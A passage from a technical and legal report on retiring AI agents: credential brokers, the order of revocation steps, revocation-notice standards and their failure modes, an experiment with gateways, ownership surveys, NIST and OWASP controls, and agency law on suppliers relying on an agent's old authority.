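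5. If somebody revokes the grant early, the broker revokes every key recorded under it.

Suppose the invoice agent's grant ends on 30 September, and on 1 September the agent requests a key for 90 days. Without the limit in step 4, the key would work until 30 November, two months after the grant ended. With the limit, it expires on 30 September. If the manager revoked the grant on 10 September, the key would still work for another 20 days, so step 5 is also necessary. Some services issue keys without expiry dates, and the broker would have to delete those itself when the grant ended.

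The broker should apply the same rules to keys that the agent's other accounts request. Otherwise nightly-export could get key 2 with a new 90-day lifetime, and the company would again have to trace it through the logs. The agent must also be unable to create keys directly, or the broker's list will be incomplete.

*AI Identity* (2026) reports that the Non-Human Identity Management Group recommends a registry with a named owner for every identity a company issues. It also describes AIMS, a scheme whose credentials bind an agent to the person or organisation that owns it. Both would help an administrator find out whom to ask about nightly-export.

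Tying everything to the original grant can stop work that people want to continue. The finance team may have come to depend on the nightly report, which would fail after 30 September. The broker could warn them a week earlier, so that someone could approve a new grant and take responsibility for the report. If nobody responds, the report stops, which is usually better than leaving an ownerless account in the accounting system. For payroll, the company should require someone to decide before the deadline whether to renew the grant.

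A broker can control only the credentials it creates. It won't have a record of a password that the agent copied from a document, or a folder that the agent shared with an outsider while using the manager's browser session. The company therefore still has to search for unrecorded access when the job ends, though there should be much less to find.

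## Carrying out a revocation and confirming that it worked

A company that retires the invoice agent has to make changes in several systems, and the order matters because one step can block another. For example, if the company revokes the agent's credentials too early, it may be unable to delete a webhook that only those credentials can remove. It also has to test that the access is gone, since a service can report success while some of the access still works.

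### Ten items to remove

Suppose the company retires the agent on the morning of Thursday 1 October. To make a list, an administrator can go through the five layers of authority that Surapani and colleagues distinguish: the human user, the company that operates the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools they call. After adding what a search for unrecorded access turned up, the administrator has ten items:

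1. The manager's grant, with its refresh token.
2. An access token that the agent obtained at 08:55 and that lasts 60 minutes.
3. The purchase-order agent's token, which it received through the invoice agent and which also lasts 60 minutes.
4. A token for a supplier's ordering system, which came from the supplier's own issuer.
5. A payment in the queue for 18:00.
6. A webhook in the accounting system that sends the agent new invoices.
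7. A webhook in the mail system that reports new messages. Only the agent's own credential can delete it.
8. A key that the agent created for a nightly report.
9. The agent's client registration with the company's issuer.
10. The agent card that tells other agents how to reach it.

The company's services check only a token's signature and expiry date. A change made at the token's issuer takes up to a minute to reach all of the issuer's servers. The finance team wants to keep the nightly report, so it has taken over the report's account and given it a new key.

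### The order of a planned retirement

1. At 09:00, the administrator stops the issuer from giving the agent new credentials by suspending its client registration. This also blocks renewals and exchanges of any token that came from the agent. Otherwise the agent could replace its tokens as fast as the company revoked them.
2. At 09:05, the administrator blocks the agent at the gateways, because its existing token would otherwise work for most of another hour. The administrator then disables any standby agent and shuts down the invoice agent's software.
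3. At 09:10, the administrator deletes both webhooks so that no new event can start the agent. For the mail webhook, a clean-up program uses the agent's token, and the gateway lets only that request through.
4. At 09:20, the administrator revokes the grant and the purchase-order agent's token, deletes the key, and asks the supplier to revoke its token. Nothing on the list needs these credentials any more.
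5. At 09:30, the manager settles the work in progress by cancelling the 18:00 payment. If the company still owes the money, somebody can approve a new payment under their own authority.
6. At 09:40, the administrator removes the agent card.
7. From 10:15, the administrator tests whether any of the old access still works.
8. The administrator saves the test results with the logs of the retirement.
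9. The administrator checks again later, because some items can't be tested yet.

Stopping new credentials comes first because it limits how long existing ones can last. The agent can't have obtained a token after 09:01, so all its tokens from the company's issuer expire by 10:01. If the administrator had spent the first half-hour on webhooks, the agent could have kept renewing its token, and the limit would have moved to 10:31. Zhu and Wang's shutdown protocol also stops new credentials before installing fences at the services.

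Some of the other steps can happen in a different order. If the payment were due at 09:15, the manager should cancel it before anyone changes the webhooks. The company could also have avoided the problem by retiring the agent in the evening, after the payment run. The agent card can wait until 09:40 because removing it doesn't stop anyone who already has a copy, whereas the gateway block does.

The administrator should save the webhooks' delivery histories as evidence before step 3 and note the time of each change, since the tests depend on knowing when each item should have stopped working.

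### When someone may have stolen a credential

Now suppose the company sees the agent's token in use from an unfamiliar address at 09:00. The planned order would leave the grant and the key in place for another 20 minutes while the administrator deals with webhooks. That delay is harmless when the only user is a well-behaved agent, but the attacker's agent in Microsoft's case got from a search to stolen data in a quarter of that time.

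The company should therefore cut off access first, without waiting to find out who else uses the key. It should block the agent at the gateways, suspend its registration, revoke the grant, delete the key and cancel the payment, all within a few minutes and with several people working at once if possible. The gateway block may not be enough, because a thief could send the token straight to a service, which would accept it until 10:01. To prevent that, the company has to block the agent's account in each service.

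This makes the clean-up harder. The mail webhook stays in place until it expires, so it may send notices for several more days. The nightly report fails if the finance team hasn't replaced its key. If the thief may have reached the purchase-order agent too, the company has to suspend that agent even though the budgeting agent still needs it.

The list also gets longer, because the company has to replace every secret the agent could read. The company should treat anything the agent's account has created since the theft as the thief's until somebody shows otherwise.

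One person can copy logs while others cut off access, but the company shouldn't delay the cutoff to collect evidence. It should also avoid wiping the agent's server, which may hold the only record of what the thief asked for.

Many alarms turn out to be false, and cutting off a legitimate agent can stop a day's work. Whether to cut off an agent before investigating should depend on what it can do. An agent that reads public price lists can keep running for ten minutes while somebody checks the address. If an agent can pay suppliers, interrupting it needlessly is usually less harmful than leaving it running for a thief to use. If the gateway can distinguish between types of action, the company could immediately block payments and bulk exports but allow ordinary reads while it investigates. A thief could still use those reads to copy data slowly.

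### Suspending the agent before deleting it

The administrator suspended the agent's registration at 09:00 and hasn't deleted it. If an unexpected job fails on Friday, the company can restore the registration in minutes instead of setting it up again. An investigator can still see its settings, such as the addresses where the issuer sent authorization codes.

The drawback of switching an agent off is that it may be switched back on. A colleague trying to fix a failed job might do this without knowing why the agent was off, and software that keeps systems in line with a saved configuration might do it automatically.

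How much access reactivation would restore depends on what else the company has removed. If it had only suspended the agent, reactivation could restore the grant, the key and the webhooks. In the planned order, the company revokes or deletes all three within half an hour. A reactivated registration would then have no grant, although an agent that can request tokens on its own behalf might still get a token. The company should therefore suspend the identity but remove the credentials immediately.

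A company that suspends an agent's registration before deleting it should set a deletion date and require a second person to approve any reactivation before then. Thirty days would cover a month-end job that depends on the agent. A quarterly job might need three months, which would leave the registration open to reactivation for three times as long. After a suspected theft, the company should keep the suspended record until the investigation ends and make sure that nobody can reactivate it from an account the thief may control.

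### How a revocation notice reaches a gateway

When the administrator revokes the grant at 09:20, the issuer updates its own record. A gateway that stores a copy of the agent's permissions keeps using it until the copy expires or a revocation notice arrives.

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such notices. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, 2024) defines a profile for the notices and an interface for managing streams of them. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025, along with a companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the notices themselves. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, list Cisco, Google, IBM and Okta among the framework's adopters.

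A notice about the invoice agent could travel like this:

1. Before any revocation, a receiver that serves the company's gateways sets up a stream with the issuer. It chooses which events it wants and whether the issuer should push notices to it or hold them until the receiver asks.
2. When the administrator revokes the agent's access, the issuer signs a "session revoked" notice and pushes it to the receiver.
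3. The receiver checks the notice, stores it and replies with status code 202 ("Accepted").
4. The receiver works out which permissions the notice affects and tells its gateways to refuse them.

The reply in step 3 deliberately comes before the work in step 4. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, advises receivers to reply as soon as they have validated and stored a notice and to do everything else afterwards, so that the sender doesn't have to wait. After the reply, the receiver can't count on the sender to send the notice again. Backman and colleagues also point out that these notices "are not commands", so a receiver may ignore any it has no use for. A 202 reply therefore shows that the notice arrived, but not that any gateway has acted on it.

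The notice also has to identify the right access. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) is intended for "human or robotic users", so it can cover agents. But its standard list of credential types includes passwords, certificates and security keys, not API keys, so a sender and receiver have to agree on a name for API keys to exchange notices about them. A notice can identify a session, a user or a combination. If it gave only the manager's email address, the receiver couldn't tell whether to cut off the invoice agent or everything the manager uses.

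*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets out the minimum that products need to work together. OpenID Foundation members were to vote on the profile between 26 September and 10 October 2026 (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). A product can conform by supporting just one of three kinds of notice: revoked sessions, changed credentials or changes in a device's compliance with security rules. A company that buys a conforming product for its agents should therefore check that it handles revoked sessions.

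The profile also requires a way for the receiver to test the stream by asking the issuer for a test notice. This is worth doing before a retirement, because the stream may have failed months ago without anyone noticing. The test covers the route from the issuer to the receiver, but not the route from the receiver to its gateways.

Parecki's Global Token Revocation draft covers an earlier step, in which a security tool asks an issuer to revoke all of one user's tokens. Like RFC 7009, the draft makes revocation compulsory only for refresh tokens. The issuer replies with status code 204 to show that revocation has begun, and can optionally send a "session revoked" notice later to confirm that revocation has finished.

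The draft requires the issuer to make the user sign in again before it issues new tokens. That suits a person whose laptop was stolen, but it is less reliable for retiring an agent, because the manager will probably sign in the next morning anyway. The draft doesn't require the issuer to delete the manager's recorded consent, so the agent's client might then be able to get a new token without asking for consent again. To prevent that, the company would have to revoke the grant as well. Parecki let the draft expire in August 2026, and it has no formal standing at the IETF.

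### Six stages of a revocation

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, a different paper from the one on VERA, divide a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in its queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the notice |
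| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the access and sent a receipt |
| C5 | No action that relied on the access has taken effect during a fixed period of observation |

They count a revocation as complete for a period *W* only if:

Complete(*W*) = C0, and for every gateway *g*, C4(*g*) and C5(*g*, *W*)

The stages in between are signs of progress, but they can't establish whether the revocation is complete. Two companies could have identical issuer and receiver records up to C3 but different outcomes. In the first, every gateway receives the notice and refuses the agent. In the second, one connection fails and a gateway lets a payment through. Anyone who looks only at the records up to C3 has to give both companies the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

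The verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period that the company chose beforehand. A gateway missing from the list could still accept the agent, and a listed gateway could accept it again after the period ends if somebody restores the old settings.

If an action takes effect after the revocation, Liu and colleagues keep the verdict at "violated" even if the gateway's receipt arrives later. This makes sense because a late receipt doesn't undo a payment, which somebody still has to deal with.

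### An experiment with eight gateways

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a notice reaches C3 but goes no further. They set up eight gateways in Amazon's cloud, each with a stored permission for the same agent. Two receivers took in notices for four gateways each. The issuer was Keycloak, an open-source identity server.

In each round, the researchers revoked the permission and sent 225 tool calls. Any call that a gateway allowed would create a file or a database record. In the fault rounds, a network rule stopped the second receiver from contacting its four gateways, while everything else kept working.

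| Round | Second receiver's reply | Gateways refusing the agent | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Notice accepted and stored | 8 of 8 | 0 of 225 |
| Fault | Notice accepted and stored | 4 of 8 | 112 of 225 |
| After repair | Notice still stored | 8 of 8 | 0 of 225 |

An issuer that relied on the receiver's reply would have seen no difference between a normal round and a fault round. The researchers ran the sequence 30 times, then 30 more times on a newly built copy of the system, and got the same result every time. They counted the files and database records separately instead of trusting the gateways' replies. The fault rounds also show that the calls could take effect, so the zeros in the other rounds can't be due to a broken test.

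The 112 calls are 49.78% of 225, a percentage that comes from the experiment's design and is not a failure rate. The researchers assigned exactly 112 calls to the second receiver's gateways before the experiment began, so cutting off those gateways was bound to let 112 calls through. If they had cut off only two gateways with 28 calls each, the figure would have been 24.9%. The experiment shows that a lost notice can let calls through, but it doesn't measure how often notices get lost in real companies.

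A second experiment used a live agent, built on gpt-4.1-mini, that could react to what happened. The agent worked on ten tasks involving files and databases, and the researchers revoked its access after its first tool call. They ran each task twice with the revocation notice delivered and twice with the notice stored but not passed on.

With working delivery, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateway refused them all. With the fault, it made another 344 calls, which all went through and changed files or databases 145 times. The call totals differ partly because an agent that keeps getting refusals soon gives up, so they don't measure how much more dangerous the fault is. The number of changes, 145 against none, is a clearer comparison. Even with the fault, 4 of the 20 runs changed nothing, because the agent had already stopped or its later calls made no changes.

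The agent completed only 4 of the 60 task runs in this experiment, which included runs without any revocation. The results are therefore better evidence of what an agent may attempt after a revocation than of what a competent agent would achieve. The researchers also wrote their own software to connect Keycloak's notices to the agent's permissions, and a commercial product might fail at different points.

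### Reaching the gateways that missed a notice

A receiver can fetch notices instead of waiting for them. In another test by Liu and colleagues, a gateway kept allowing the agent's calls until its receiver fetched new notices from Keycloak, and then refused all 225 calls. Fetching doesn't recover a pushed notice that the receiver has already acknowledged, because Keycloak no longer lists it as pending. In that case, the repair has to start from the missing gateway receipt.

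The researchers also compared ten delivery methods in a simulation of 1,000 gateways. When 20% of the direct notices failed to arrive, gateways that regularly checked a central log each accepted about 51 calls after the revocation. That number fell to about 0.9 when the issuer pushed notices and gateways could also get missed ones from each other or from a log, but this took about eight messages per gateway instead of six. When half the notices failed, the second method still let through fewer than two calls per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages, more than the limit of 8.1 the researchers had chosen. A company that handles payments might accept the extra messages.

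Gateways that checked the current status on every request, and refused access if they received no response, also blocked some legitimate work. In the simulation, this reduced availability by 20%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that high-impact work could pause, go through a live check with the issuer, or stop while receipts are missing. If a gateway's receipt hasn't arrived by 09:25, for example, the administrator could take that gateway offline. This would interrupt every agent that uses it, so it makes more sense for a payment gateway than for one that serves a product catalogue.

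### Testing the old access

The administrator should try each old credential and also check for any activity since the revocation. A refusal shows that one credential failed at one service, but not whether a queued job has made a payment through another account.

For the first part, the administrator needs a copy of each credential, so the company shouldn't destroy them all at step 4. It can keep the copies in a vault that the agent can't reach and destroy them after the last test. A few precautions make the results more reliable:

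- Wait until the item should have stopped working, and try several times, because one refusal proves little.
- Use a harmless request, such as reading a test invoice, in case it succeeds.
- Send the request both through the gateway and directly to the service. If the gateway blocks everything from the agent, a refusal there doesn't show whether the token has expired.
- Make the same request with a valid credential. If that fails too, the service may simply be down.
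- Revoke anything the test creates. If the old refresh token still works, the test itself will produce a new access token.

The administrator shouldn't try the supplier's token without the supplier's permission, because the agent's right to use that system has ended. The company has to ask the supplier to run the test. It should also tell its own security staff about the tests, or the staff may treat them as an attack.

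For the second part, the administrator checks records that the agent and gateway don't control, such as the payment service's list of completed payments and the accounting system's history of changes. The check should cover everything from 09:00, since an action between the first step and the last token's expiry would also need explaining.

Gateway receipts alone do not confirm that a revocation worked. Liu and colleagues applied three rules to eight prepared cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. The rule that accepted a stored notice as proof wrongly passed the other seven. The rule that required receipts from all the gateways wrongly passed five, including three in which the gateway had allowed a call or an action had taken effect. Their full rule made no mistakes, but they designed it and the cases together, so the result is more a check of the software than an independent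 trial.

### What remains

This is the administrator's record at noon on 1 October. It allows 30 minutes for the deleted key to stop working and an hour for late webhook messages.

| Item | Action | Test | Latest possible use | Status at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and refresh token | Revoked at 09:20, after renewals stopped | Try to renew | 09:01 | Removed |
| Access token | Blocked at the gateways and left to expire | Read a test invoice by both routes | 10:01 | Expired |
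| Purchase-order agent's token | Revoked at 09:20 | Read a test order by both routes | 10:01 | Expired |
| Supplier's token | Asked the supplier to revoke it | The supplier tries it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Queued payment | Cancelled at 09:30 | Check completed payments after 18:00 | 18:00 | Awaiting test |
| Accounting webhook | Deleted at 09:10 | Enter a test invoice and watch the old address | 10:10 | Removed |
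| Mail webhook | Deleted at 09:10 with the agent's token | Send a test email and watch the old address | 10:10 | Removed |
| Key for the nightly report | Deleted at 09:20 | Try it repeatedly and check the service's log | 09:50 | Removed |
| Client registration | Suspended at 09:00 | Request a token as the agent | No limit if somebody reactivates it | Suspended |
| Agent card | Removed at 09:40 | Fetch it and watch for calls to the old address | 09:40 on Friday, from a daily copy | Awaiting test |

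What remains is everything that anyone granted to the agent or that the agent created, minus everything the company has verified as removed or expired. If *G* is the set of things granted, *C* the set of things created and *V*(*t*) the set verified by time *t*, then:

*R*(*t*) = (*G* ∪ *C*) \ *V*(*t*)

An item leaves *R* only when a test confirms that it is gone. Six of the ten items pass by noon, so four remain. The supplier's token is one of them, because an item whose status is unknown counts as remaining. The supplier may well have revoked it at 09:25, but has so far only acknowledged the request. The suspended registration also counts as remaining, since one click could restore it.

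This rule will sometimes overstate the danger. The queued payment stays on the list all afternoon even though the manager has almost certainly stopped it. But the opposite rule, which treats an item as gone unless somebody shows that it still works, would have taken the supplier's token off the list at noon without any evidence that it was gone. The status column helps readers distinguish a cancelled payment from the more worrying case of a token nobody can account for.

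The administrator then works through the rest of the open items. Shortly after 18:00, the list of completed payments shows that the money didn't leave, so three items remain. On Friday morning, the last daily copy of the agent card should be out of date and no calls are arriving at the old address, which leaves two. On 8 October, the supplier tries its token, is refused, and finds that the token hasn't been used since the request. On 30 October, the administrator deletes the registration and confirms that the issuer no longer recognises it, which clears the last item.

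An empty list means only that the company has dealt with everything it knew about, so the administrator should search for unrecorded access again after a month and after the next quarter ends. A quarterly job won't show up before then. If a forgotten timer uses the agent's old approval on 31 December, it becomes an eleventh item on the list, and the company also has to look for anything the timer created.

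## Who is responsible: ownership, standards and law

The administrator in that example could change almost every system on the list, but in many companies nobody can. An engineer built the agent, a manager uses it, the security team runs the issuer and the gateways, and an outside vendor may host the software.

### Four parties with part of the access

| Party | What they can remove | What they may not know |
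|---|---|---|
| The engineer who built the agent | Keys in its settings, timers, webhooks | That the job is over |
| The manager who uses it | Their own consent, waiting payments | Which keys and webhooks exist |
| The security team | Tokens from the company's issuer, access through the gateways | What the agent was for, and who still needs it |
| The vendor that hosts it | The running software, its memory, copies of credentials | Whether the company has cancelled the credentials |

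Suppose the manager tells the vendor that the invoice work is finished. The vendor shuts down the software but keeps its copy of a key, since the key belongs to the customer. The key still works, although everyone has behaved reasonably. The security team could cancel it, but nobody has told them that the job is over, and the engineer who knew what the key opened changed teams in August.

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that responsibility for a withdrawn AI system is often split among vendors, developers, managers and others, and that organisations avoid assigning blame because of the legal and reputational risk. Frimpong is mainly concerned with wider effects, such as corrupted data and lost skills, but the same incentive applies to credentials, because someone who admits that an old key is theirs may be blamed for leaving it active.

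### What companies report

In a survey of 383 IT and security professionals, 78% said their organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026). Unclear ownership was among the biggest problems for 51%. Only 14% had fully automated the creation and removal of these identities, while 27% did it entirely by hand. After a possible exposure, 24% took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential.

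The 78% includes companies with a draft policy or an unwritten routine, so it isn't the share of companies that do nothing. It also isn't clear how a company with rules for creating identities but none for removing them would have answered. The figure covers much more than agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) reports that most respondents counted service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots as AI identities.

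Oasis Security, which sells products for managing such identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, though Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The survey ran in August and September 2025, so some of these companies may have written a policy since.

1Password asked 1,000 employees who is held accountable in practice for what AI agents do. Atwell reports that 24% named team or department leaders, 19% the person using the agent, 17% the company's leadership, 13% the security team and 5% the agent itself. When 1Password then asked who should be accountable, 65% gave a different answer from their first.

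Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because the respondents worked at different companies, and companies can reasonably have different rules. The 65% is more worrying, since it shows that most respondents disagreed with their own company's rule. However, 1Password asked about responsibility for agents' actions, not for removing their access. A company could hold a department head accountable for an agent's mistakes and still have a clear rule that the security team cancels the agent's keys.

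### What the standards require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must apply to most of their systems. Other organisations can adopt it voluntarily, or a contract may require them to.

The most relevant controls in NIST SP 800-53 are AC-2, on account management, and PS-4, on personnel termination. AC-2 covers service accounts as well as people's accounts. It requires an organisation to assign account managers, notify them when an account is no longer needed, review accounts regularly, and disable or remove accounts under its own policy. PS-4 requires an organisation to disable a departing person's access, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview and recover its property.

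A federal agency whose AI agent signs in through a service account already has duties under AC-2. But both controls let the organisation choose the deadlines, so an agency could set a limit of several days and still comply. AC-2 also deals with accounts, so it may not cover an agent's webhooks and agent card, which can remain after the account is gone.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, published a list for non-human identities in 2025. Astrix's *OWASP NHI Top 10* describes the first entry, "improper offboarding", as the failure to deactivate or remove service accounts, access keys and similar identities that are no longer needed. This often happens after an application is abandoned, an employee leaves, or a manager stops being responsible for the identity.

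The OWASP list doesn't bind anyone. *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025) describes it as a community project led by experts from security companies, including Astrix, so ranking improper offboarding first reflects their judgement and perhaps their interests. The list also doesn't settle who should do the offboarding. A DZone article on the list describes general confusion about whether non-human identities belong to the identity-management team, the IT department or the security team.

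NIST's work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper asks the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and suggests SCIM as one way to revoke an agent's identity across several systems. The first phase would cover agents inside a company but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would offer little help with a supplier's agent that still has access to the company's systems.

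NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November 2026, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, still listed the project as "soliciting comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the centre's current term for AI.) The centre had published a summary of the comments but no project description. It plans to produce a non-binding practice guide with worked examples.

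### Where rules for departing staff fit badly

Many companies manage agents with the systems they built for employees. In 1Password's survey, 35% of respondents said their companies did this, and another 21% had no formal approach. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, based on a survey of more than 300 security executives, also describes companies applying human identity policies to agents. Okta sells identity software, so it benefits when companies believe these policies aren't enough.

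The staff process is better than no process, because somebody at least approves and reviews the access. It works well when an employee leaves and nobody else needs the agents they created, but it can remove too little access or too much.

In NIST SP 800-53, the personnel termination control (PS-4) applies only when a person leaves. It would not have removed the invoice agent's access when the job ended, because the agent's manager still works for the company. The account management control (AC-2) does cover accounts that are no longer needed, but somebody has to notice and report them.

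When a manager leaves, the finance team may still need an agent that uses the manager's credentials. Revoking those credentials stops the team's work, but keeping them active lets the agent continue under the authority of someone who has left. South recommends planning for changes of ownership and not tying an agent's management to one user. This is difficult with current tools because OAuth was designed for individual users and no popular protocol supports an agent that works for a whole team.

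There is no good equivalent of an exit interview for an AI agent. A departing employee can return a laptop and list the accounts they used. The company can ask an agent for a similar list but can't rely on the answer, and another copy of the agent may be running on the vendor's servers.

### When a supplier was never told

A company may be legally bound by what an agent does even after ending the agent's authority internally. Agency law, which governs people who act for others (their principals), distinguishes actual authority, which the principal has given the agent, from apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorized because of something the principal said or did.

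The Restatement (Third) of Agency is a summary of US law that courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 3.11, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts until an outsider dealing with the agent can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also cites *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879. A husband led a trader to believe that his wife could buy goods on his credit. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but he still had to pay for what she bought afterwards because the trader didn't know about his insanity.

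Suppose the finance manager writes to a packaging supplier in July that the invoice agent may confirm repeat orders of up to €5,000. The company pays for six such orders. On 1 October the manager ends the agent's authority, but nobody tells the supplier. On 6 October a copy of the agent that the vendor forgot to shut down confirms an order for €4,200, and the supplier delivers the goods.

The company can prove that the agent had no actual authority on 6 October. But the supplier had the manager's letter, six paid orders and no reason to suspect a change. If the ordinary rules of agency apply, the company probably has to pay. The result could change with the facts:

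| What was different | Is the company bound? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manager had emailed the supplier on 1 October | Probably not | The supplier knew that the authority had ended |
| The order was for €40,000 | Probably not | The letter set a limit of €5,000 |
| The supplier's system checked the agent's credential and rejected it | Probably not | The supplier had a clear warning |
| The supplier had never dealt with the company and relied on the agent's own claims | Probably not | The belief has to come from something the company said or did |
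| The company had removed the agent card but told nobody | Probably yes | The supplier had no reason to look at the card again |

Even if the company isn't bound by the order, it would normally have to return the goods or pay for what it keeps.

The simplest protection would have been an end date in the July letter. If the manager had written that the agent could confirm orders "until 30 September", the supplier could hardly have relied on the letter on 6 October, even without another notice.

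### Whether agency law applies to software

Legal sources disagree on whether an AI agent can have apparent authority. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Blycha and colleagues also write that an AI agent "is not an agent in law", but they still apply the rule on apparent authority to AI agents. They argue that some of the reasons behind agency law may apply even more strongly to software, partly because an AI agent can create sub-agents faster than anyone could review them.

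The choice of theory may not matter much to the packaging supplier. If the agent is only an instrument, the supplier can argue that the order was the company's own message, sent through its own system. The supplier had the same reasons to believe the message under either theory.

The theories are more likely to lead to different results when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Suppose the July letter hadn't mentioned a limit, and the agent confirmed an order for €40,000. Under agency law, the company could argue that it never appeared to authorise an order eight times the agent's internal limit. If the order counts as the company's own message, the company might find it harder to disown.

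Blycha and colleagues cite two related cases. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. Neither case was about authority that had ended, so they give only limited guidance on the supplier's order.

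A company bound by a former employee's order could try to recover the money from the employee. An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so the company can recover the €4,200 only from another person or organisation. Here that would be the vendor that left the copy running, if the contract makes the vendor responsible.

### A proposal to combine legal and technical revocation

Blycha and colleagues propose that the legal act of ending an agent's authority should also invalidate every credential derived from that authority. This resembles cascading revocation in OAuth, but a contract would set its legal effect. It would work roughly like this:

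1. A registry links each agent to a person or organisation that is legally responsible for it, and to the contracts that define its authority.
2. When that authority ends, a control system invalidates the agent's credential and all credentials derived from it, including those of its sub-agents.
3. The control system notifies checking software at each organisation the agent deals with, and that software refuses the agent's requests.
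4. The system records when the authority ended, when each organisation received the notice and what it refused afterwards.

An organisation that misses the notice stops accepting the credential when it expires. The contract can also treat a revocation as notice to the supplier from the moment the system records it. It can specify who bears any loss that occurs before the supplier's software receives the revocation. A supplier that accepted an order after the check failed would struggle to claim it had reasonably relied on the agent.

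This would have prevented the problem with the packaging supplier if the supplier had joined the scheme. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a registry entry gives notice to outsiders without such a contract depends on legislation. They also list empirical testing as an open question and leave the exact message formats for later.

The contract could also delay revocation. Under the proposal, revocation takes effect only after any agreed periods for notice or for correcting a breach have ended. If a contract gave the vendor ten days to correct a breach, the agent might keep its access for those ten days. The company should therefore insist on a right to suspend the agent immediately.

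The contract should also let a shared helper, such as the purchase-order agent, keep any credential that rests on another valid authority.

### Duties to settle before the agent starts

The company doesn't need a new legal system to avoid most of these problems. It can assign five duties when it approves the agent.

Jason Meller of 1Password told Help Net Security that whoever authorised the agent's access should be accountable, regardless of who typed the prompts. This is a good starting point, because somebody usually has to approve access and the approval leaves a record. But the manager, the engineer and the security team may each have approved a different part, and any of them may leave. The company should therefore name one owner for the whole agent, with a deputy. The owner doesn't need the technical rights to delete everything, but must be able to make the others act. In an emergency,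 the security team should be able to cut off the agent without waiting for the owner.

Whoever approves an agent's access should set an end date, and the agent's owner should report if the job ends sooner. If the owner doesn't ask for an extension, the security team suspends the agent on the end date.

The owner should keep a list of outsiders who deal with the agent, such as suppliers, and notify them on the day its authority ends. The notice should identify the agent, state when its authority ended, explain what happens to open orders and name a new contact. The owner should ask for a reply, because the company may later have to prove that a supplier received the notice. Notice protects the company even if the supplier ignores it, since the supplier can no longer reasonably rely on the agent's authority. But notice might not oblige the supplier to revoke the agent's token for the supplier's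 own system, so the company should put that duty in the supply contract.

**Vendor deletion and revocation terms.** If a vendor processes personal data for a company, Article 28 of the GDPR requires their contract to make the vendor delete or return the data when the service ends, unless the law requires the vendor to keep it. That doesn't cover a key that contains no personal data. The contract should therefore also require the vendor to:

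- stop every copy of the agent and destroy its credentials within a fixed time, such as one hour in an emergency or one working day otherwise
- list everything the agent created and every subcontractor that received access
- hand over the logs before deleting its own copies, including backups
- keep control of the agent's old webhook addresses until the company has confirmed that nothing calls them
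- pay for losses caused by a copy it failed to stop.

These terms have to remain in force after the contract ends, because that is when the company needs them. A small customer may be unable to change a large vendor's standard terms, but it can still limit the damage by giving the vendor only short-lived credentials that the customer can revoke on its own.

The owner should sign a record showing what the company removed, how it tested each item and what remains. Frimpong proposes a similar checklist for withdrawn AI systems, with evidence that an auditor can examine, but expects organisations to adopt it only with suitable incentives, such as a regulator's or customer's requirement. A customer could make the vendor's final payment conditional on such a record.

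The record has to show who was responsible for the work and whether it was completed. Frimpong's example is an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to select childcare-benefit claims for fraud checks. A parliamentary inquiry established what had gone wrong, but as of 2021 the government had compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims.

### How much a small agent needs

All five duties take time. Suppose a full closure takes three hours of staff time and costs €200. That is worth paying to remove a 1% chance of losing €20,000. But a company that runs 1,000 agents a month for ten minutes each would spend 3,000 hours a month on full closures, the working time of about 19 people. Employees would probably skip the procedure or create agents without telling anyone.

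For agents that can do little harm, software can carry out most of the duties:

| Duty | Invoice agent | Ten-minute agent that reads public price lists |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named manager and a deputy | The team that runs the software, recorded automatically |
| End date | 30 September, with a decision on any extension | A 15-minute token with no refresh token |
| Notice | A message to each supplier it dealt with | None, because it deals with no outsiders |
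| Vendor terms | Specific terms on copies, keys, logs and data | The company's standard contract |
| Proof of closure | A signed record with test results | A log entry showing that the token expired, and occasional tests of a sample |

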